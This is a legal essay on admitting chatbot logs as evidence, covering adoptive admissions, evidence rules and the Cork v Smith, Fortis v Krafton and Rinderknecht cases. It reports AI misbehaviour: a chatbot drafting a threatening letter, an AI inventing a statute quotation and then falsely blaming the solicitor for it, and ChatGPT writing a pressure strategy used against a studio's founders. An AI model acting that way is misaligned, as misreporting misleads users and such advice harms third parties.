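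Yannacone's argument is stronger when a party offers a chatbot's reply as proof of a fact. If prosecutors offered the reply about hidden rent to prove that the landlord was cheating on his taxes, the tenant could fairly object that nobody had shown the chatbot to be reliable and that it seemed to be guessing. But prosecutors in her case want the jury to see what she read and how she responded, which doesn't require proving anything about his taxes.

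In the same essay, Yannacone writes that the accused's messages "are not the problem" and accepts that jurors may consider the program's words to learn what the accused read. But he argues that jurors will treat the program's fluent replies as facts whatever the judge tells them, so the judge should exclude the replies.

That worry is reasonable, given how mock jurors and even judges respond to confessions they know police coerced. But excluding the replies could hurt the defendant. Without them, the tenant's "yes, go on" would look like part of her own plan, and the jury wouldn't learn that the chatbot had proposed the letter. It would be better to admit the replies and instruct jurors, as Rule 105 allows, to use them only to understand the tenant's side of the conversation.

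### When "yes, go on" adopts a proposal

Under Rule 801(d)(2)(B), a party can make someone else's statement her own by indicating that she adopts it or believes it to be true, which lawyers call an adoptive admission. The rule fits chatbots awkwardly because a "statement" under the Rules must come from a person. A court still has to decide whether the user adopted the chatbot's words, because words she didn't adopt are poor evidence of what she thought.

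The chatbot's first reply to the tenant asserted that the landlord was probably hiding rent and proposed writing him a letter. Her answer, "Yes, go on," might accept either the assertion or the proposal, or it might only mean that she wanted to keep reading. It is weak evidence that she believed the assertion and somewhat better evidence that she was interested in the letter, but wanting to see a draft does not show that she intended to mail it. If she had written, "Yes, he takes cash from everyone, put that in," she would have adopted the accusation and given a reason for believing it.

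A user's silence is harder to interpret, because few people feel any need to correct a chatbot. The committee note published with the original rule explains that adoption by silence rests on the theory that people normally protest when someone says something untrue in their presence. Courts therefore look at whether the person heard and understood the statement, had a chance to answer, and would naturally have denied it if it were false.

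If the tenant had put her phone down after reading the draft, she might have been rejecting the idea or getting ready to mail the letter, so her silence should count for almost nothing. Courts have long been wary of inferring that someone who didn't answer a letter agreed with it, and they should be at least as cautious when a user doesn't answer a chatbot.

A user's silence about one part of a chatbot's message is slightly stronger evidence that she accepted it when she responds to another part. Suppose the chatbot had written, "Since you want to frighten him over the $1,500, keep it short," and she had answered, "It's $1,800." She read the sentence closely enough to correct the amount but didn't dispute the remark about frightening him, which is some evidence that she accepted it, though she may simply have cared more about the money.

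Before this kind of evidence reaches the jury, the judge must decide some preliminary facts. The Supreme Court held in *Bourjaily v. United States* (1987) that most of these facts must be shown to be more likely true than not. Courts have not always applied this standard consistently, and Furman's committee voted in May 2026 to seek public comment on writing it into Rule 104. Under this standard, prosecutors who rely on adoption should have to persuade the judge that the tenant probably adopted the chatbot's words, and a bare "yes, go on" might not be enough.

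A user's conduct is often better evidence of adopting a chatbot's statements than any reply. In *Fortis v. Krafton*, for example, a company followed most of ChatGPT's recommendations, according to Potomac Law. If the tenant mailed the chatbot's draft word for word, prosecutors hardly need the reply "yes, go on" to show adoption. The letter isn't hearsay, because the threat in it is the alleged crime.

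### Words offered for their effect on the reader

The chatbot told the tenant that demanding money in return for silence might be a crime. Prosecutors would offer this message to show that she had read a warning and mailed the letter anyway. They wouldn't offer it to prove what the law is, since the judge will explain that.

A chatbot's warning is evidence of a user's state of mind only if she read it. In explaining Rule 104, Furman gives the similar example of a statement offered to prove someone's state of mind, which is relevant only if that person heard it. A user might easily miss a warning that sits below a draft she is about to copy. If her next message responds to the warning, there is little doubt that she read it.

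An English case illustrates this use of a chatbot's words. Mullen (2026), in *Anthony Malcolm Cork & Anor v Mark Smith*, examined 59 pages of chats between a junior solicitor at the law firm Pinsent Masons and the firm's AI program. The court had asked what power it had to release a departing liquidator from liability. The program generated a fictitious rule granting this power. When the solicitor asked for the exact wording, the program produced a fictitious quotation, followed by a statement that it wasn't fully confident and advice to check the government's legislation website.

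The solicitor apparently never checked the wording. On March 30, 2026, the day the firm sent its answer to the court, the solicitor asked about the wording again and received several more warnings. The last one, at 2:42 p.m., included a note that checking would take only a few minutes. The solicitor sent the letter at 2:51, having removed the quotation marks but left the words "which provides as follows."

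Judge Mullen established that the quotation was false by looking up the real rule, so that finding did not depend on whether the program was reliable. The warnings mattered because the solicitor had read them. Mullen questioned whether the solicitor could have honestly believed the letter, "certainly once the AI warned them" that it could not verify the text.

When the solicitor asked where the quotation had come from, the program also answered incorrectly, saying that the solicitor had supplied it. The solicitor had asked for the rule to go into the letter, but the program had made up the text ten days earlier. Anyone who relied on that answer would have wrongly blamed the solicitor for the made-up quotation.

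Mullen had both sides of the conversation and the times of key messages, but didn't settle what the solicitor intended. After the court spotted the false quotation, the solicitor used the program to help draft a second letter, which passed the quotation off as a summary of several provisions. Mullen wrote that these later chats "might be read as an attempt to create a cover story." But the solicitor had also told the program that "we dont want to mislead," and may have been trying to learn the reasoning behind the quotation without realizing there had never been any.

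Mullen thought the letters might well have come from serious carelessness and decided not to pursue contempt proceedings. The judgment makes no final findings of fact, partly because the solicitor hadn't given evidence, and it leaves the question of honesty to the profession's regulator. English and American procedure differ, but a US lawyer could use a chatbot's warnings in the same way.

### What else the jury sees

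When a party offers part of a statement, Rule 106 lets the other side introduce any other part, or any other statement, that the jury ought in fairness to consider at the same time. Since December 2023, the other side can do this even over a hearsay objection. If prosecutors show the jury "yes, go on" and the finished letter, the tenant has a strong argument for including the proposal she was answering. She can probably also add her message about not trying to scare anyone. She can't use the rule to introduce hundreds of pages of unrelated chats, and it doesn't help her if nobody kept the messages she needs.

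Rule 403 lets a judge exclude relevant evidence if the risk of unfair prejudice or of misleading the jury substantially outweighs its value as evidence. The word "substantially" means the rule favors admission. Still, if the chatbot had added three paragraphs about the landlord lying awake in fear, they would reveal little about the tenant unless she responded to them, and they might turn jurors against her. The judge could exclude those paragraphs and admit the draft she used.

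The same rule can limit the defense. Furman's report cites *United States v. Peterson* (2019), in which an appeals court upheld the exclusion of a demonstration of how easy it is to fake a text message. The defense had not tried to connect the demonstration to the messages in the case. A lawyer who wants to tell jurors that chatbots are sycophantic is likely to face a similar objection, unless the evidence concerns the model the defendant used.

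Rule 404(b) limits the use of evidence of a person's other acts. Suppose the tenant's phone also holds a chat from last year about slashing an ex-boyfriend's tires. Prosecutors can't use it to argue that she is a vengeful person and therefore probably meant to threaten her landlord. They can use other acts for a different purpose, such as proving intent, knowledge or a plan. An old chat about wording a blackmail letter would be much easier to justify on that basis than the one about tires.

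Courts have applied this rule to what people read as well as what they do. In *United States v. Curtin* (2007), police arrested a man who had arranged to meet someone presenting herself as a 14-year-old girl. He said he had expected an adult playing a role. An appeals court held that stories about sex with children on his handheld computer could help prove his intent, but it overturned his conviction because the trial judge had admitted stories without reading all of them in full. For the same reason, a judge deciding whether to admit a long chat log should have to read more than the prosecution's excerpts.

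### Proposed Rule 707

Another proposal, Rule 707, would govern AI evidence that a party offers without an expert. The party would have to show that the output was reliable, under much the same standards that Rule 702 sets for expert witnesses. The rule is meant to stop parties from avoiding those standards by presenting a machine's conclusion directly to the jury.

Proposed Federal Rule of Evidence 707 is not in force and may never be. The committee drafting it published a version for comment in August 2025 and received 59 written comments. Only three supported the rule without reservation, while 27 opposed it. In May 2026 the committee revised the draft but decided to consult technology experts before going further. Proskauer's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules* reports that the judiciary's main rules committee sent the rule back for more study in June. Bloomberg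 Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) put the earliest possible start date more than three years away. More recently, Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* described officials as "inching toward mothballing" the judiciary's AI project.

Even if Rule 707 took effect, it probably wouldn't apply to most chat logs. The May draft defines artificial intelligence broadly enough to include any chatbot, but it covers only output that would be expert testimony if a human witness gave it. The tenant's messages aren't AI output, and the chatbot's suggestion of a letter isn't an expert opinion. The committee also replaced the term "machine-generated," partly to make clear that the rule doesn't cover items such as emails and data extracted from cellphones.

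The rule could apply if prosecutors used a chatbot's reply to prove a technical fact, such as that a mixture of chemicals is poisonous. It could also apply if a party had an AI program read 400 pages of chats and report that the user intended fraud. As logs get longer, more lawyers will be tempted to do this. They should have to prove the program is accurate, since Gemini mislabeled many messages in the study of delusional users.

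### Privilege

Privilege can prevent the other side from obtaining a log. In *United States v. Heppner*, the FBI searched the home of Bradley Heppner, a financial executive, when it arrested him in November 2025. According to the law firm Greenberg Traurig, Heppner's lawyers later identified about 31 of the seized documents as records of exchanges with an AI service, including reports on his possible defense strategy. Judge Jed Rakoff ruled in February 2026 that neither attorney-client privilege nor the protection for material prepared for litigation applied to these records.

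Potomac Law reports that courts in Michigan, Colorado and Texas have protected some litigants' AI conversations, often because the litigant was acting without a lawyer or hadn't disclosed anything to an opponent. These rulings determine who can read a log, and a judge can order a party to hand one over without deciding whether it accurately reflects what the user thought.

### Entrapment and the source of an intention

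The tenant generally can't defend herself by arguing that she would never have thought of blackmail without the chatbot. A person who commits a burglary on purpose is guilty even if a friend suggested it. The main exception is entrapment, which applies when the government induces a crime that the defendant was not already disposed to commit.

The leading case is *Jacobson v. United States* (1992). In 1984 Keith Jacobson, a Nebraska farmer, ordered two magazines containing photographs of nude boys. This was legal at the time, but Congress soon outlawed it. Over the next 26 months, two government agencies wrote to him under the names of five invented organizations and a fictitious pen pal. They asked about his sexual interests and encouraged him to see buying such material as a stand against censorship. In 1987 he ordered an illegal magazine from them, and they arrested him. A search of his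 house found no illegal material except what the government had sent.

The Supreme Court overturned his conviction by five votes to four. It held that the government had to prove beyond a reasonable doubt that he was disposed to commit the crime before its agents first approached him. His eventual order couldn't prove this, because by then he had received more than two years of encouragement. The dissenting justices pointed out that he had accepted both times he was offered a chance to buy. They thought a jury could reasonably conclude that he had needed little persuading.

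The entrapment defense covers only pressure from government agents or people working for them. An ordinary commercial chatbot is neither, so the tenant can't use the defense. If undercover police had been running the chatbot, prosecutors would have to prove that she was ready to commit blackmail before the conversation began. Her opening message shows that she was angry, but it doesn't mention demanding money. But the Court said in *Jacobson* that promptly accepting a simple offer to commit a crime shows predisposition, so it would count against her if she had mailed the letter after a single suggestion.

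With a commercial chatbot, her lawyer can still cite the letter's origin to argue that she never intended to threaten anyone, perhaps because she copied out a draft without thinking about what it demanded. If the jury decides that she understood the threat and meant to make it, she is guilty even though the chatbot proposed it. At most, the judge might consider the chatbot's role at sentencing.

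## Fortis v. Krafton: a chief executive follows a chatbot's plan

When someone carries out a plan that a chatbot wrote, his conduct can show that he adopted it even if his own messages have disappeared. This happened in a dispute over Unknown Worlds, the studio behind the game *Subnautica*. Changhan Kim, chief executive of the studio's South Korean owner, Krafton, asked ChatGPT for help avoiding a payment of up to $250 million. Krafton then followed most of a strategy that ChatGPT wrote. Kim deleted the chats, but he had already pasted some replies into messages to colleagues.

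The studio's former shareholders sued in Delaware's Court of Chancery through a representative, Fortis Advisors. Vice Chancellor Will (2026) ruled for them on March 16 in *Fortis Advisors, LLC v. Krafton, Inc*. Will heard the case without a jury and had to decide only which facts were more likely true than not, a much lower standard of proof than a criminal trial requires.

### The deal

Krafton bought Unknown Worlds in October 2021 for $500 million plus an earnout, a later payment that depends on how well the business does. If the studio's revenue passed $69.8 million, Krafton would owe the sellers $3.12 for each further dollar, up to $250 million. About $80 million of extra revenue would trigger the maximum.

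The earnout period ran to the end of 2025, with an option to extend it by six months, so Krafton could save money if a successful game came out late. To protect the sellers, the contract left three people in control of the studio and its launch dates: the founders, Charlie Cleveland and Max McGuire, and Ted Gill, who ran the business. Krafton could fire them only for "Cause," which meant a felony, gross misconduct, intentional fraud or dishonesty, or wrongful disclosure of secrets.

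By May 2025 the studio planned to release *Subnautica 2* on August 14 in early access, in which players buy an unfinished game and help improve it. Krafton's finance team projected that the launch would lead to an earnout of $191.8 million, or $242.2 million in the best case. In its analysis, Krafton valued the studio at only about $93.5 million.

### From complaint to takeover

On May 20, Kim told Cleveland that paying the earnout could sharply reduce the studio's book value, and that he would be held responsible because he had been in charge of the investment. He asked whether there was "a need to rush the release." On June 1, he complained to Maria Park, Krafton's head of corporate development, that the contract was a "bad deal" and that a director who acted like a "pushover" would be failing in his legal duty. Park replied that the game wasn't in such bad shape, and mentioned "potential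 litigation."

On June 2, Park warned Kim in a Slack message that Krafton would probably still owe the earnout even if it dismissed the studio's leaders with cause. She also worried about a lawsuit and damage to the company's reputation. Dhanawade, Favia and Stanger attribute this warning to Krafton's legal team in *How a Buyer's AI Conversations Sank Its Earnout Avoidance Strategy*, but the message Will quotes came from Park.

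Kim consulted ChatGPT, then told Park that it "starts to answer" that the earnout would be hard to cancel. If so, he wrote, Krafton could "only be dragged around." "Starts" may mean that ChatGPT's earlier answers had been more encouraging, but Kim testified through a translator, so his exact wording in English may mean little.

At ChatGPT's suggestion, Kim formed a task force called Project X to negotiate a "deal" on the earnout or carry out a "Take Over" of the studio. On June 4, Krafton's head of strategy, Richard Yoon, circulated a plan after talking to Kim. It included a draft announcement that told fans the founders had not been involved in the game and suggested the game would be late.

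Kim also asked ChatGPT what to do if the negotiations failed. It wrote a "Response Strategy to a 'No-Deal' Scenario," which he shared with Yoon. Will describes this chat alongside events of June 5 but doesn't give its date.

Krafton and the studio's leaders discussed a buyout, but the talks stalled. On June 27, Yoon told Kim that it "might actually be easier to just do a takeover." Kim replied, "Set a date." On July 1, Krafton fired Cleveland, McGuire and Gill. The only reason it gave was that they intended to release the game prematurely.

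### The strategy and the conduct

Will wrote that Krafton "followed most of ChatGPT's recommendations" over the following month, and set out three matches:

| What ChatGPT recommended | What Krafton did |
|---|---|
| Keep saying that quality and fans' trust come first, and counter the image of a large corporation fighting a small studio | Posted a message to fans on the studio's websites on June 12, without involving the studio. It falsely said that the founders were considering an invitation to lead the game again |
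| Lock down publishing rights on consoles and on Steam, the biggest online store for the studio's PC games | Took control of publishing on Steam so that the studio couldn't release the game, and didn't give it back when Gill asked |
| Prepare materials for a legal defense | Sent the founders a legal letter on June 10 with three demands, and collected evidence of Cleveland's film work and social media posts |

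ChatGPT had also recommended offering retention packages to key staff and combining pressure with incentives. Will doesn't connect either recommendation to anything Krafton did.

The third match is weak evidence that Kim was following ChatGPT, because almost any company that expects a lawsuit will collect documents and have its lawyers write a letter. The Steam lockout is stronger evidence because it is a specific and aggressive step, but Krafton might have thought of it without help, since blocking access to the store is an obvious way to stop a release.

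Yoon circulated a draft of the message to fans on June 4, possibly before ChatGPT wrote the no-deal strategy, so the idea for the message may have come from Krafton's staff or from an earlier chat. Kim later suggested having ChatGPT write the message. He told colleagues that its goal was to "secure public support from fans and legal validation of our legitimacy." Kim's own words are better evidence of his purpose than anything in ChatGPT's strategy.

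Fortis didn't need to prove that ChatGPT thought of each step first. If Krafton locked the studio out of Steam to stop the release, its purpose was the same whether the idea came from a chatbot, a lawyer or Kim himself. The match between ChatGPT's advice and Krafton's actions is still useful because it suggests that the steps belonged to one plan.

### Why the judge rejected Krafton's reasons

During the lawsuit, Krafton stopped relying on the claim that the leaders had wanted to release the game too early. It argued instead that Cleveland and McGuire had secretly abandoned their jobs, with Gill covering for them, and that all three had downloaded confidential files.

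Both claims were partly true. Cleveland was spending about four hours a week on the studio's business, mostly on a possible *Subnautica* film, and McGuire had moved to research on the social effects of games. Together they had downloaded more than 170,000 files. But Krafton's executives had known about the new roles and supported them. Will called the downloads wrong but found that the three were trying to protect the studio's work during a takeover. They kept the files confidential and returned them. Krafton was relying on the part of the contract that covered dishonesty, so it had to prove an intent to deceive, and neither claim showed one.

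Krafton would therefore have lost even if nobody had seen ChatGPT's strategy. The court had to decide whether the studio's leaders had been dishonest, and Kim's reasons for wanting them gone could not show whether they had been.

Kim's reasons mattered to Krafton's second argument, that it would have fired the three over the downloads alone if it had known about them. To test this claim, Will looked at what the company had been trying to do in June. She cited the earnout projections, Kim's complaints, Park's warning, Kim's reply about ChatGPT, Project X and, in a footnote, the no-deal strategy. Krafton learned of the downloads only after July 1, so they couldn't explain what it had done in June. Will concluded that the company's real aim was to limit what it had to pay and that it "went searching for a pretext."

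This finding mainly concerns the reasons Krafton gave at trial. Will said less about the original reason, since Krafton no longer relied on it. But she doubted the new board's statement that the game wasn't ready, noting testimony that Krafton's publishing team had supported the release.

Some lawyers give ChatGPT's strategy a larger role in the decision. Farber and Panitchpakdi (2026) exaggerate when they write, in *AI in the Courtroom and the Boardroom*, that the document didn't merely corroborate other evidence of bad faith: "It was the evidence." Will cited much else. Dhanawade and colleagues are more accurate in saying that the court treated the chatbot's recommendations as evidence of Krafton's strategic intent, but recommendations are evidence of the recipient's intent only if he follows them, as Kim did.

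### What Kim brought to the chat

Kim already wanted to avoid the earnout when ChatGPT told him on June 2 that it would be hard to cancel. He had led the purchase of Unknown Worlds and thought Krafton had paid too much. He had questioned the release date in May, and Park's warning shows that he was considering dismissals before June 2.

Will credits ChatGPT with the idea of a task force, and ChatGPT combined the Steam lockout, the public message and the legal preparations into a single plan. The part of the plan that Will quotes recommends having replacements ready in case people resign or leave, but it doesn't advise firing anyone. The decision to fire the three leaders seems to have been Krafton's own.

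Earlier chats might complicate this division. Kim acknowledged making "dozens" of ChatGPT inquiries a day on general business, according to PC Gamer's *After Krafton denied its CEO consulted with ChatGPT on the Subnautica 2*. One of them may have encouraged his view that the contract was unfair. But he had an obvious motive, and nothing in the opinion suggests that it came from a chatbot.

Sycophancy is also a poor explanation for his persistence. Both Park and ChatGPT had told him the earnout would be hard to escape, but he kept looking for a way. ChatGPT became more useful to him when he asked about strategy. Levine and Medina (2026) point out in *The CEO's Chatbot History At Trial* that a chatbot may advise against trying to avoid a payment and still suggest ways to do it.

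Krafton described these events differently. Kim testified that he had learned the founders weren't directly involved in *Subnautica 2* and that he had consulted his legal, finance, corporate and public relations teams. He said he used ChatGPT "just like Google search" to get faster answers about Krafton's rights. The company said Project X was partly an effort to repair relationships and get the founders back to work, according to PC Gamer's *Krafton CEO allegedly asked ChatGPT to help him find a way out*.

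Some of the evidence fits this account, including the legal letter's demand that Cleveland and McGuire return to leading the game. But Krafton had accepted their new roles the year before, and its objections became urgent only after the earnout projections arrived. After a May 27 meeting at which some executives called the game unready, Thiago Oliveira, a Krafton employee assigned to support the studio, told a colleague he was starting to think that people were inventing excuses not to pay.

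### What the chat log alone would have proved

The court never had a complete chat log. ChatGPT's replies survived because Kim had pasted them into Slack messages, which Krafton had to hand over, but his prompts were gone, according to Levine and Medina. The court therefore could not see exactly what he had asked.

On its own, the no-deal strategy would have shown that Kim had received an aggressive plan, but very little about what he intended to do with it. ChatGPT wrote the phrase "pressure and leverage package", however damning it sounds. Kim might have typed "How do I take the studio away from its founders?" or "What are our options if the talks fail?" A cautious executive could easily ask the second question and then reject the answer.

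His prompts would have helped show what he wanted. If he had asked how to block the studio from Steam before ChatGPT mentioned it, the log would be good evidence that he wanted that at the time. It still wouldn't show whether he changed his mind the next day, or whether anyone at Krafton acted on the idea.

The Slack messages fill some of these gaps. They show Kim complaining about the contract in his own words and sending ChatGPT's plan to the executive working on the takeover. Yoon agreed at trial that Kim had sent him messages of "GPT making recommendations," as GamesRadar+'s *Krafton CEO confirms he "actually searched on ChatGPT" for "faster answers" amid* reports. These messages are only moderate evidence that Kim had accepted the plan, because people also forward advice they think is bad or haven't decided about. Krafton's conduct in June is much stronger evidence.

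The ChatGPT strategy made the story easier to follow, but Will could probably have reached the same conclusion about Krafton's purpose without any of the ChatGPT material. She would still have had the earnout projections, the "pushover" complaint, Park's warning, the Project X emails about a takeover, Kim's stated goal for the message to fans, the Steam lockout and "Set a date."

### The deleted chats

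Fortis asked the court to order Krafton to hand over Kim's original queries. Krafton answered that the queries no longer existed and that the documents it had already produced contained everything relevant from ChatGPT. At trial, Kim admitted that he had deleted specific, relevant chats, including the one from June 2. According to PC Gamer, the no-deal chat was also gone, although others from around the same time survived.

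Kim testified that he deleted chats containing confidential company information because OpenAI could use it for training. This explanation is hard to test, because the chats most useful to Fortis were also likely to contain confidential information. In Kim's favor, he left ChatGPT's replies in Slack, and someone determined to hide the plan would probably have tried to delete those too.

The timing looks worse for him because Park had mentioned potential litigation on June 1 and warned of a lawsuit on June 2, the day of the first known chat. Levine and Medina nevertheless write that the chats dated from before anyone could reasonably have anticipated litigation. It also matters when he deleted the chats, since deleting one the day he wrote it is different from deleting it after Fortis sued on July 10, but Will doesn't give the date.

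When a party destroys evidence, a court can sometimes draw an adverse inference, which means assuming that the evidence would have hurt that party. Farber and Panitchpakdi say that Kim's deletions gave the court reason to consider one, but Will mentioned the deletions only in a footnote and drew no inference from them. An adverse inference would have been an imprecise way to establish what Kim was thinking, because a judge could assume that the missing prompts were damaging without knowing whether he had proposed the Steam lockout or only asked about his options.

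The deletions might have mattered more later in the case. *Court of Chancery Imposes Sanctions for Spoliation of Signal Messages*, by Tosch Hoggatt, Goudiss and colleagues, reports that another judge of the same court punished a party in May 2026 for destroying messages.

Krafton accused the other side of destroying ChatGPT data as well. On the day of the firings, Cleveland reminded McGuire and Gill in a group chat to check their company ChatGPT accounts and "make sure there's nothing incriminating there." Krafton treated this as proof that they had deleted evidence. Unless Cleveland was joking, the message suggests he worried about what the accounts might contain, but it doesn't show that anyone deleted anything. Will's opinion doesn't mention it.

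### The remedy and the settlement

Will ordered Krafton to reinstate Gill as the studio's chief executive and restore his access to Steam. She barred the company from using the studio's board to interfere with his decision about when to launch the game. She didn't reinstate Cleveland and McGuire, because restoring Gill was enough to give the sellers back the control they had bargained for. She also extended the earnout period to September 15, 2026, adding the 258 days between Gill's firing and the ruling. The sellers could extend it by another six months.

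Krafton said it "respectfully" disagreed and was evaluating its options, according to TweakTown's *Krafton loses court case, Subnautica 2 dev team reinstated and gets fair*. *Subnautica 2 Devs Are Getting Higher Bonuses Than They Were Contractually Obligated* (Parreno, 2026) reports that the game sold 4 million copies in early access. The two sides then settled, apparently without an appeal, and filed a notice of dismissal on June 30, 2026, according to NSP News.

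Krafton agreed to pay bonuses to all the studio's staff, and Gill agreed to leave again. Kim was the chief executive who had used ChatGPT to avoid paying, though the headline of The Next Web's *Krafton agrees to pay Subnautica 2 bonuses after CEO who used ChatGPT* (2026) gives the impression that it was the one who left.

The case settled before the court ruled on the second phase, which would have dealt with damages and examined Kim's purpose more directly. The contract prohibited Krafton from taking any action whose primary business purpose was to deprive the sellers of the earnout, and Will had not decided whether the company broke that promise.

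## United States v. Rinderknecht: ChatGPT logs before two juries

In *Fortis v. Krafton*, the two sides mostly agreed about what Krafton had done, and the ChatGPT material helped explain why. In *United States v. Rinderknecht*, federal prosecutors in Los Angeles put ChatGPT logs to a harder use, helping to prove that Jonathan Rinderknecht had started a fire at all. The first jury deadlocked in June 2026, with ten of 12 jurors favoring acquittal. A second jury convicted him that November.

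The fire began at about 12:12 a.m. on January 1, 2025, in a hillside clearing above Pacific Palisades in Los Angeles. Firefighters quickly contained it, but prosecutors say it smoldered underground until high winds revived it on January 7. The resulting Palisades Fire killed a dozen people and destroyed more than 6,800 structures, according to Axios' *Palisades arson suspect allegedly used ChatGPT to create images of burning city* (2025).

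Rinderknecht, an Uber driver, had dropped off his last passenger nearby shortly before midnight. His lawyers accepted that he was at the clearing around the time the fire started, as Hannah, Watt and Andone report in *The Palisades Fire arson trial ended in a jury deadlock and mistrial*. But prosecutors had no direct evidence that he lit it, according to Claims Journal's *10 Jurors Said Palisades Fire Suspect Isn’t Guilty* (2026). Investigators found his DNA on a barbecue lighter in his car but couldn't prove that a lighter had started the fire. The defense blamed New Year's fireworks, and witnesses testified that they heard some in the area, although Rinderknecht had told investigators he saw "zero fireworks."

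Prosecutors offered the chats mainly as evidence of motive, and how much the chats mattered depended on what else the jurors believed. If a firework started the fire, Rinderknecht's anger had nothing to do with it. If someone lit it deliberately and he was the only person there, prosecutors hardly needed to show a motive. The chats could help prosecutors most with a juror who was unsure whether the fire was deliberate, or who thought someone else might have been on the hillside. That juror could reasonably think that a man who hated the rich was more likely than other people to burn a hillside above their houses, although very few of the many people who resent the rich light fires.

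### What he typed, and when

Michael Montevidoni, the lead investigator from the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives (ATF), testified that Rinderknecht had asked ChatGPT thousands of questions about his relationships, politics and much else. "He treated it like a diary," Montevidoni said, according to *ATF Agent Reveals Palisades Arson Suspect's Fire-Focused Internet Use in Testimony* (2026). The chats that drew the most attention were these:

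| Date | What he typed | Prosecution's inference | Innocent reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2024, more than five months before the fire | Requests for pictures of burning forests and a burning city | He was fascinated by fire | He wanted political art about inequality and climate change |
| July 2024 | Complaints that corporations were "enslaving the population" | He resented the wealthy enough to attack their neighborhood | He held a fairly common political view |
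| Not given in the AP or CNN reports | "Why am I so angry all the time?" | His anger led him to take revenge on society | He wanted help with his anger |
| Around the end of December 2024 | Angry messages about his life, while he was also writing to a woman who had rejected him | He was lonely and furious just before the fire | He was upset about being alone on New Year's Eve |
| January 1, 2025, soon after the fire began | A question about whether someone is at fault for a fire that their cigarette started | He was planting an innocent explanation | He was worried or curious about the cause |

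The picture requests are the oldest item but received the most publicity. On July 11, 2024, Rinderknecht asked for "a dystopian painting" in several parts, according to an affidavit quoted by the AI Incident Database. Futurism's *Suspect Fantasized About Arson on ChatGPT Before Setting Deadly Fire* quotes more of the prompt, in which the rich are "watching the world burn down" and "laughing, enjoying themselves, and dancing."

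Prosecutors argued that Rinderknecht set a fire to take revenge on the rich. In the picture, however, the rich enjoy the fire while everyone else suffers, which seems closer to accusing them than to wanting to burn their homes. His Google history fits the prosecution's theory better. It included the phrase "fires burning against a wealthy city," according to a Bloomberg report carried by News Times, *ChatGPT pushed back on LA fire suspect's vision of burning city* (2026).

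The charging papers also mention a French rap song whose video shows burning money. Rinderknecht had played it nine times in four days, according to Gizmodo. His ChatGPT prompts are better evidence of his thinking than the song, because he had to describe the scenes himself. But they were requests for pictures, made almost half a year before the fire.

The question about his anger is good evidence that he was often angry around the time he typed it. Neither AP nor CNN quotes ChatGPT's reply or the messages before the question, so ChatGPT may already have told him that he sounded angry. Even if he raised the subject himself, asking why he was so angry suggests that he saw the anger as a problem, which one would not expect from a man planning revenge.

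The chats from around the end of December are more useful because they are close to the fire. Montevidoni said they were "consistently showing anger and frustration," according to iNFOnews.ca's *Prosecutors paint Palisades Fire suspect as a premeditated arsonist in opening statements*. ChatGPT might have made Rinderknecht angrier by taking his side, since agreeable replies can make people feel more justified in a quarrel. But anger can be a motive whatever its source, so a sycophantic reply would not have weakened the prosecution's point much. The prosecution's bigger problem was connecting the anger to the crime. Rinderknecht's lawyer, Steve Haney, told Fortune (2026) that the theory that his client lit a fire because he didn't have a date "speaks for itself."

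Haney told jurors that Rinderknecht had never asked for a picture of a fire he set himself or expressed a wish to set one. A chat that Futurism described after the arrest comes closer to showing such a wish than the pictures do, because it concerns something he actually burned. About a month before the hillside fire, Rinderknecht told ChatGPT that he had felt "amazing" and "liberated" after burning a Bible. But people who burn a Bible usually do it because it is a Bible, so his pleasure may have had little to do with fire.

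### When ChatGPT refused

ChatGPT refused a prompt in which Rinderknecht described burning trees, a tsunami and people "screaming and suffering and drowning." It said the request still broke its content policy, partly because it depicted "widespread suffering." Rinderknecht replied, "That's the reality." He also swore at the chatbot and told it to "stick to what you said initially," with environmental destruction on the left side of the picture.

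The jurors saw a transcript of this exchange. A defense lawyer could not easily blame the scene on a sycophantic chatbot, because Rinderknecht kept asking for the violence after ChatGPT objected to it. His persistence is good evidence that he wanted the picture.

It is much weaker evidence that he wanted a real fire. ChatGPT objected to what the picture would show and did not warn him against hurting anyone, so he was not ignoring a warning about his own conduct. "That's the reality" also suggests he saw the picture as a comment on the world as it was. People swear at software that doesn't do what they want, whatever they are trying to make.

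The words "what you said initially" suggest that ChatGPT had earlier proposed or agreed to a version of the picture, and that Rinderknecht was asking it to return to that version. Some of the layout may therefore have been ChatGPT's idea. The idea of depicting a fire was probably Rinderknecht's, since Montevidoni testified that many of the prompts asked for burning forests.

Judge Anne Hwang let prosecutors show the first jury the prompts but not the pictures that ChatGPT made from them. Haney had argued that the pictures would be "very, very prejudicial." The ruling also made sense because it separated the user's contribution from the model's. A user who types "forests burning" chooses the subject, but the program determines the height of the flames, the color of the sky and the expression on each face. Jurors who saw the pictures might have attributed those details to Rinderknecht.

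The ruling also had a drawback, since any pictures he rejected could have helped show what he wanted. But the jury probably got most of that information from the prompts and his complaints to ChatGPT.

### Logs made for an audience

The cigarette question is the hardest item to interpret because Rinderknecht recorded himself asking it. After the fire began, he called 911 more than a dozen times, but at first the calls failed because of poor reception. He recorded his phone's screen as he dialed 911 and then asked ChatGPT about the cigarette. California Insider's *Defendant in Deadly LA Wildfires Wanted ‘Revenge Against Society,’ Prosecutor Says* quotes the question as beginning, "Are you at fault if a fire is lift," apparently a typo for "lit."

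Prosecutors said Rinderknecht was trying to mislead investigators by preserving "a more innocent explanation" for the fire. If they were right, he typed the question for someone else to read later, and this part of the log doesn't record a private thought.

Rinderknecht probably made the recording to show someone. Phones log calls, and ChatGPT normally saves a user's questions, so he didn't need a video to remember what he had done. But an innocent man might also want proof that he had tried to report a fire, especially if his calls weren't going through. Montevidoni said Rinderknecht had told ChatGPT about his fear of government surveillance, and someone that suspicious of the authorities might well expect them to blame him.

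Even if Rinderknecht made the recording for other people, it wasn't necessarily false. If he had been smoking in the clearing, he may have feared that he had started the fire by accident, which would explain both the question and the recording without making him an arsonist. ATF investigators later ruled out a cigarette as the cause, but he couldn't have known that at the time. If he had just lit the brush with a lighter, however, the question was probably meant to mislead.

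How a juror reads the question therefore depends heavily on whether the juror already thinks he lit the fire. Evidence from outside the chat, such as whether he had been smoking that night and whether he later offered investigators the recording or a story about a cigarette, could make that reading less circular.

Even without such evidence, the question modestly supports the prosecution's case. Most people who come across a brush fire don't ask a chatbot who would be legally at fault, and someone who only wanted to prove that he had called for help could have stopped recording after the 911 calls. The question is better evidence than the July pictures because it concerns a real fire, minutes after it began.

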